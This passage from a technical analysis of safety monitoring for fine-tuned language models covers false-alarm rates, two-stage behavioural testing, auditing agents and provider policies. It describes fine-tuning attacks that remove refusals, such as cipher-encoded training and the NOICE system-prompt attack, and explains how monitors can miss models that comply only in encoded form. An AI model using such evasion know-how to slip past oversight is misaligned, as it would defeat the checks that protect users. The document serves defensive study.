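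The provider can also sample replies while the customer is using the model. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model complies with it, a random sample of 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of including at least one harmful reply, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. The judge must also detect the harm, which is difficult if the reply is written in a cipher. Sampling by risk, for instance with a probe run on each request, could reduce the number of replies to judge. Combining the probe with a judge in this way is plausible, but the cipher study tested only the probe.

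## What false alarms cost a fine-tuning service

When the monitor flags a copy, the provider may hold it back, retrain it or refuse to deploy it. If the alarm is false, the customer may face the delay, retraining or refusal even though their model was safe. How many alarms are false depends on the monitor's error rates, how common unsafe copies are, and what the provider is trying to detect.

### What counts as a false alarm

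Suppose a software company fine-tunes a model to complete its Python code, the training weakens the model's refusals, and the monitor flags the fine-tuned model. This is a false alarm if the provider is looking for malicious customers, because the company meant no harm, but a correct one if the provider is looking for harmful compliance. A customer can also try to remove a model's refusals and fail, in which case the model is still safe despite the customer's malicious intent.

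The choice of target changes how many jobs are truly positive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs produce an unsafe copy of the model, and 20 of those 100 come from customers who wanted an unsafe model. Then 1% of jobs are positive if the target is harmful compliance, and 0.2% are positive if it is malicious intent.

Harmful compliance is a better target for a refusal-direction monitor than the customer's intent. Activations contain no direct information about why a customer chose the training data, and a model that no longer refuses harmful requests can help a criminal whether or not the customer intended that. Intent matters later, when the provider chooses between helping the customer repair the model and closing the account.

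Some false alarms detect a real rise in harmful compliance that is not enough to make the copy unsafe by the provider's definition. If the provider defines an unsafe copy as one that complies with more than 5% of harmful requests, an alarm about a copy at 4.5% counts as false even if its parent complied with only 1%. A provider that records the copy's measured rate with each false alarm can tell such cases from alarms about copies that haven't changed.

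### The share of alarms that are correct

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, which is the share of jobs that produce an unsafe copy. Let $m$ be the miss rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate. Out of all jobs, a share $\pi(1-m)$ are unsafe and flagged, and a share $(1-\pi)a$ are safe and flagged. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)\,a}.$$

The next table applies this to 10,000 jobs, using the trait-space monitor's miss rate of 1.8% and false-alarm rate of 2%. A refusal monitor's error rates could be much worse.

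| Unsafe jobs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 982 | 180 | 85% |
| 100 (1%) | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 10 | 200 | 5% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the rows, because nearly all the jobs in each row are safe. At a base rate of 0.1%, the provider would investigate about 20 safe copies for each unsafe one.

The middle row's result would be worse if the target were malicious intent, because only about 20 of the 296 alarms (7%) would concern malicious customers.

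Lowering the false-alarm rate improves the share of correct alarms far more than lowering the miss rate does. At a base rate of 1%, cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% raises the share from 33% to 66%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 2% and the miss rate rises from 1.8% to 20%, the share falls only from 33% to 29%, although the provider then overlooks 20 per 100 unsafe copies instead of about two. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate. Demonstrating a false-alarm rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 independent safe runs without an alarm, according to the formula in the section on thresholds.

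The trait-space monitor was tested on only 12 safe runs, so a false-alarm rate of 22% per run cannot be ruled out. At that rate, if 1% of jobs were unsafe, the monitor would raise 2,178 false alarms per 10,000 jobs, and only 4% of its alarms would be correct.

The base rates here are assumptions. On the pages describing their checks, OpenAI and Microsoft don't state how many fine-tuned models fail. Egler and colleagues give no real-world rate in their study of auditing agents. Malicious jobs may well be rarer than 0.1%. Unsafe copies could be much more common than 1%, since training on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

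A provider can estimate its own base rate by running the full behavioural test on randomly chosen copies. If it tests 300 and finds three unsafe, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 2.9%. Over that range, the share of correct alarms runs from 9% to 59%, so the provider still can't tell whether most alarms are correct.

### A second test for flagged copies

The provider can wrongly flag fewer customers by treating the monitor's alarm only as a reason to test further. In this two-stage design, the monitor checks every copy. Each flagged copy then answers a set of harmful requests, a judge labels the replies, and the provider acts only if the measured compliance rate is too high.

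This comparison of token use assumes that the monitor uses 200 reading prompts of about 50 tokens each, and that the behavioural test uses 500 requests with replies of 300 tokens. One full behavioural test generates 150,000 tokens. The table gives totals for 10,000 jobs, 296 of which the monitor flags.

| | Two stages | Full test of every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes for the monitor | 2 million | 0 |
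| Tokens generated | 44 million | 1.5 billion |
| Replies judged | 148,000 | 5 million |

The two-stage design generates 3% as many tokens as the full design. It reduces computation somewhat less, because reading a 50-token prompt takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating 50 tokens. Including prompts, the customers' models process about 150 million tokens in the two-stage design, or 9% of the 1.75 billion in the full one. Generated tokens usually take longer than prompt tokens because the model produces them one after another.

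These totals leave out calibration. Measuring 59 reference copies with 1,700 requests each would generate another 30 million tokens at the same reply length, but the provider would do this only once for each parent model. Testing a random 1% of the copies that the monitor passed would add 15 million tokens.

#### How the error rates combine

Suppose the behavioural test misses 10% of the unsafe copies that reach it and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, it confirms 88 of the 98 correct alarms and 10 of the 198 false ones. About 90% of the copies that both the monitor and the test flag are then unsafe. At a base rate of 0.1%, that share falls to 47%.

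The second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't catch an unsafe copy that the monitor passed. The provider acts on $0.982 \times 0.9 = 88\%$ of unsafe copies, so the combined miss rate is 12%. The provider can catch some of the missed copies by lowering the monitor's threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 10% instead of 2%, it would send about 1,090 copies to the second stage and generate around 160 million tokens, still 11% of the tokens needed to test every copy. A 10% rate is also easier to establish, since it takes 29 safe runs without an alarm instead of 149.

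#### Correlated errors

The two stages may well make the same mistakes. Some copies had learned to answer with a single letter, and Llama Guard mislabelled their replies as unsafe. The new format could also lower the projection, in which case both stages would flag these copies for the same harmless change.

Assuming independent errors is therefore too optimistic. If the second stage wrongly fails 30% of the safe copies that the monitor flags, instead of 5%, it confirms 59 false alarms, and the share of confirmed alarms that are correct falls from 90% to 60%. The provider has to measure the second stage's false-alarm rate on safe copies that the monitor has flagged, because the rate on a random sample of safe copies could be much lower.

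Correlated misses spoil the random tests that are supposed to reveal what the monitor misses. If a copy complies only with harmful requests written in a private code, and both the monitor and the behavioural test use plain English, the copy will pass the random test too, and the provider will underestimate how much its monitor misses. Correlated misses don't increase the combined miss rate, because a copy that both stages would miss counts only once.

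The provider can make shared errors less likely by using different requests in the two stages, choosing a judge it has checked on replies in the customer's format, and having a person read some of the replies before acting. It should also run the second test with the system prompt from the customer's training data. Egler and colleagues report an audit of a model trained with NOICE, an attack whose system prompt tells the model to discuss safety policy and then answer anyway. The model complied with 0.67% of a benchmark's harmful requests when given an ordinary system prompt, and with 31.33% when given the prompt from its training data.

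### An auditing agent as the second test

A fixed set of requests can't adapt to what a particular customer's data contain. An auditing agent, which is a language model with tools and instructions to investigate a fine-tuning job, can read the data and design its own tests. The agent in the study by Egler and colleagues was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They avoided the larger Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with explicit ciphers. The agent could use these tools as often as it liked:

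- a viewer that shows individual training examples;
- a summary of the whole dataset, which a smaller model compiles in chunks of 100 examples;
- a way to put the same prompt to the parent and the copy;
- HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests;
- a version of HEx-PHI that the agent can adapt, for instance by adding a system prompt or encoding the requests;
- a Python interpreter.

At the end, the agent scored the job's risk from 0 to 10. In one audit, it worked out a substitution cipher from three examples and asked both models how to make a bomb. The parent didn't understand the question, while the copy gave an encoded harmful answer that the agent could decode.

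The researchers made the 13 test models from OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. Eight were attacks and five were harmless jobs. The agent audited each model 20 times in every configuration. The 56.2% detection rate given earlier, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, is for an agent with all the tools, when a score of 9 or more counts as an alarm.

That 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on 100 audits of only five harmless models. One percent of 100 audits is a single audit, and when the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection with all tools fell to 6.2%. Even if the agent had never flagged any of the harmless models, five independent models would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45% for new customers.

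More tools did not always help. Without the summary and the Python interpreter, the agent detected 45.3% of attacks with no false alarms, and its AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.811 when it had them. Repeating the audit helped more. For agents with only the data viewer and model queries, detection with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4% when an eleventh agent reviewed the findings of ten earlier audits and investigated further.

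A single audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average. Auditing the 296 flagged copies once would cost about $300, and auditing all 10,000 about $10,000. The ten-audit version would presumably cost more than ten times as much, and the benchmark and summary tools add to the price.

The agent's mistakes also show that whether an alarm is false depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Egler and colleagues counted the model trained on Alpaca as harmless because nobody had designed the data to attack it. But when the agent asked in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter by 13 places, for ways to destroy property, the parent model decoded the request and refused, while the fine-tuned copy wrote the list. A high score for this copy is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to detect harmful intent, but arguably correct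 if it is meant to detect harmful compliance. The agent was clearly wrong to rate a model trained on links between proteins and diseases as high-risk, because it mistook the data for false medical information. A medical customer would bear the consequences of that error.

An auditing agent therefore works better alongside the behavioural test than as a replacement for it. If the provider released every flagged copy that the agent scored below 9, it would release 43 of the 98 unsafe copies, assuming the agent's detection rate were the same for these copies. The provider can use the behavioural test to determine whether a copy complies with too many harmful requests, and use the audit to find extra requests for that test and evidence about whether the customer intended the result.

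### Responses by their cost to the customer

The response should depend on how likely the alarm is to be correct. Suppose a response would cost a wrongly flagged customer $c$ and would prevent harm worth $h$ if the copy is unsafe. If a share $p$ of such alarms are correct, the response is worthwhile when

$$p\,h > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{h}{c} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If 33% of alarms are correct, responding to them is justified only when the harm prevented by a correct alarm, $h$, is at least twice the cost to the customer of a false one. If 5% are correct, $h$ must be about 20 times that cost. After the second stage, when 90% are correct, a ninth of the cost is enough. The provider can rarely estimate $h$, but the ratios show why a response that is reasonable after two tests may not be after one.

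| Response | Cost to a wrongly flagged customer | Effect if the copy is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Almost none | None until someone acts on the record |
| Delay release for the second test | Hours or days | Keeps the copy from users during the test |
| Retrain with a safety penalty | Another training run and perhaps a weaker model | Restores refusals if the penalty works |
| Filter the replies | Slower replies and some wrongful blocks | Stops the harm that the filter recognises |
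| Refuse to deploy | The whole product | Prevents all use on the service |

Logging suits scores just below the threshold, but it offers no protection by itself. When only the monitor has raised an alarm, the natural response is to delay deployment briefly for a second test. If that test takes four hours, the 198 wrongly flagged customers in the main example lose about 800 hours in total, a small loss compared with 198 refusals to deploy.

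Retraining is more promising for accidental damage than for attacks, because an honest customer has no reason to resist it. *Learning to Stay Safe*, which uses a classifier to find risky training examples, adjusts the strength of its penalty to each batch. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,s.$$

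The KL term measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the safe reference model's, and $s$ is the estimated risk, from 0 to 1. If the limits for $\beta$ are 0.1 and 0.9, a harmless batch trains the model almost normally, while the riskiest batches mostly pull it back towards the reference.

In the paper's main test on harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning gave five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters an attack success rate of about 97%. With the adaptive penalty, the rates were between 1.7% and 9.1%. An existing method that applies a fixed constraint during training did nearly as well on the Llama models, at 4.3% and 6.7%, but left the two Qwen models at about 14%. These reductions are large, but the models were trained on openly harmful examples, which are easier to recognise than code or invoices that happen to weaken refusals. The penalty could also harm customers whose data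 is sensitive but legitimate. If the classifier rates questions about poisons as risky, the penalty will limit what the model learns from the examples a toxicology service needs.

After retraining, the provider should rerun both the behavioural test and the monitor. A penalty that keeps a model close to its parent is likely to bring the projection back towards normal, but the earlier fixed-probe experiments showed that normal activations don't guarantee safe replies.

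An output filter, which screens each reply before the user sees it, lets the customer keep the model. It adds a delay and a cost to every request, and it also raises false alarms. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless replies and the customer's model writes 100,000 of them a day, users will get no answer 500 times a day. The results for OpenAI's moderation filter on ciphers suggested that an output filter is also a weak defence against encoded replies.

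Refusing to deploy a model hurts an honest customer more than any other response, so the provider should base that decision on measured harmful compliance. The monitor yields only a number, which the customer can neither check nor act on. Judged replies show what went wrong, and if the customer thinks the judge was mistaken, the two sides can argue about specific replies.

A provider can also escalate in steps. OpenAI describes such a process for requests to GPT-5, though not specifically for fine-tuning. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue, usually after seven days.

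### What the large providers do in late 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft both test the behaviour of fine-tuned models and refuse to deploy any that fail. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, such as hate, illicit advice and self-harm instructions. If the share of examples that pass falls below a category's fixed threshold, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. The guide suggests retraining with more data aimed at those categories.

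A safe model has 13 chances to fail, one for each category. If each check wrongly fails 0.5% of safe models and the errors are independent, 6% of safe models will fail at least one. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds or the error rates, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

Microsoft checks both the training data and the finished model. If either fails, Microsoft tells the customer which categories of harm it found and doesn't charge for the job, which reduces what a false alarm costs. The customer can then revise the data and resubmit the job. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have customized Microsoft's ordinary content filters. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict on whether the model is deployable, which protects confidential data but leaves little evidence for contesting the result. When a customer pauses training, Microsoft runs the same safety evaluation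 before making the checkpoint deployable.

Neither company's page on these checks describes a way to appeal. A customer who believes the result is wrong can retrain and try again, but this doesn't help someone who has legitimate data and needs to train on it. Neither page mentions a check of the model's activations, so a refusal-direction monitor would add to current practice as these companies describe it.

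OpenAI closed fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with their base models on January 14.

Microsoft is continuing to offer fine-tuning for longer. Under its mid-2026 retirement schedule, existing customers can train GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027, and use the resulting models until October 14 of that year. In May 2026, Microsoft also announced that reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by scoring its answers, was a finished product for GPT-5, with restricted access. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl reported that Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini and that customers could still fine-tune Claude through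 Amazon.

### Medicine, security and other sensitive work

An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some customers. Suppose 500 of the 9,900 safe jobs in the main example come from medicine and security, and the monitor flags 20% of these but only about 1% of the rest. The overall rate is still 2%, but 100 of the 198 false alarms fall on 5% of the safe jobs. A hospital would have a one-in-five chance of a delay each time it updates its model.

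There are good reasons to expect such a pattern. Medical and security data are full of words such as "overdose" and "exploit", so they can cause the same kind of false alarm as the crime-fiction publisher's data. Judges and auditors can also misread this material, as the protein dataset showed. Personal information may cause similar problems. A troubleshooting table that a third-party directory attributes to Microsoft lists training data with a high concentration of personal details as a cause of safety blocks at deployment. It gives removing the responsible documents as the fix, but a clinic may have few others to train on.

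In other cases, the customer needs the model to comply. A company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses may want working attack code, and a benchmark would count providing it as harmful compliance. The alarm is then correct by the provider's general definition, and the provider has to decide whether to make an exception for this customer.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already grants exceptions of this kind for its own Nova models. Customers with an approved business use can get looser moderation in four areas: safety, sensitive content, fairness and security (AWS, *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025). Controls that protect children and privacy stay in place for everyone. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings*, the only options are to loosen security alone, the other three together, or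 all four. Amazon's *Teaching models to forget* describes the aim as reducing "over-deflection", meaning refusals of requests that the approved customer has good reason to make.

A monitor that compared such a model with the standard parent would probably flag every approved customer. Suppose 20 of 100 harmful reading prompts concern malware, and an approved security company's copy drops by 5 on those and by nothing on the others. The average drop is 1, which exceeds the threshold of 0.87 in the earlier example with ten safe copies. If the provider leaves the malware prompts out of this customer's score, the average drop is zero. The provider should still apply the usual threshold to the other 80 prompts, because approval to write attack code doesn't cover help with poisons.

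The provider should also build separate reference copies for these fields. To show that the false-alarm rate for medical customers is below 5%, it needs 59 independent safe medical runs without an alarm, and runs from online shops don't count toward that total. Until the provider has those runs, it can send each flagged medical copy to a reviewer who knows the field and keep the copy's previous version in service during the review.
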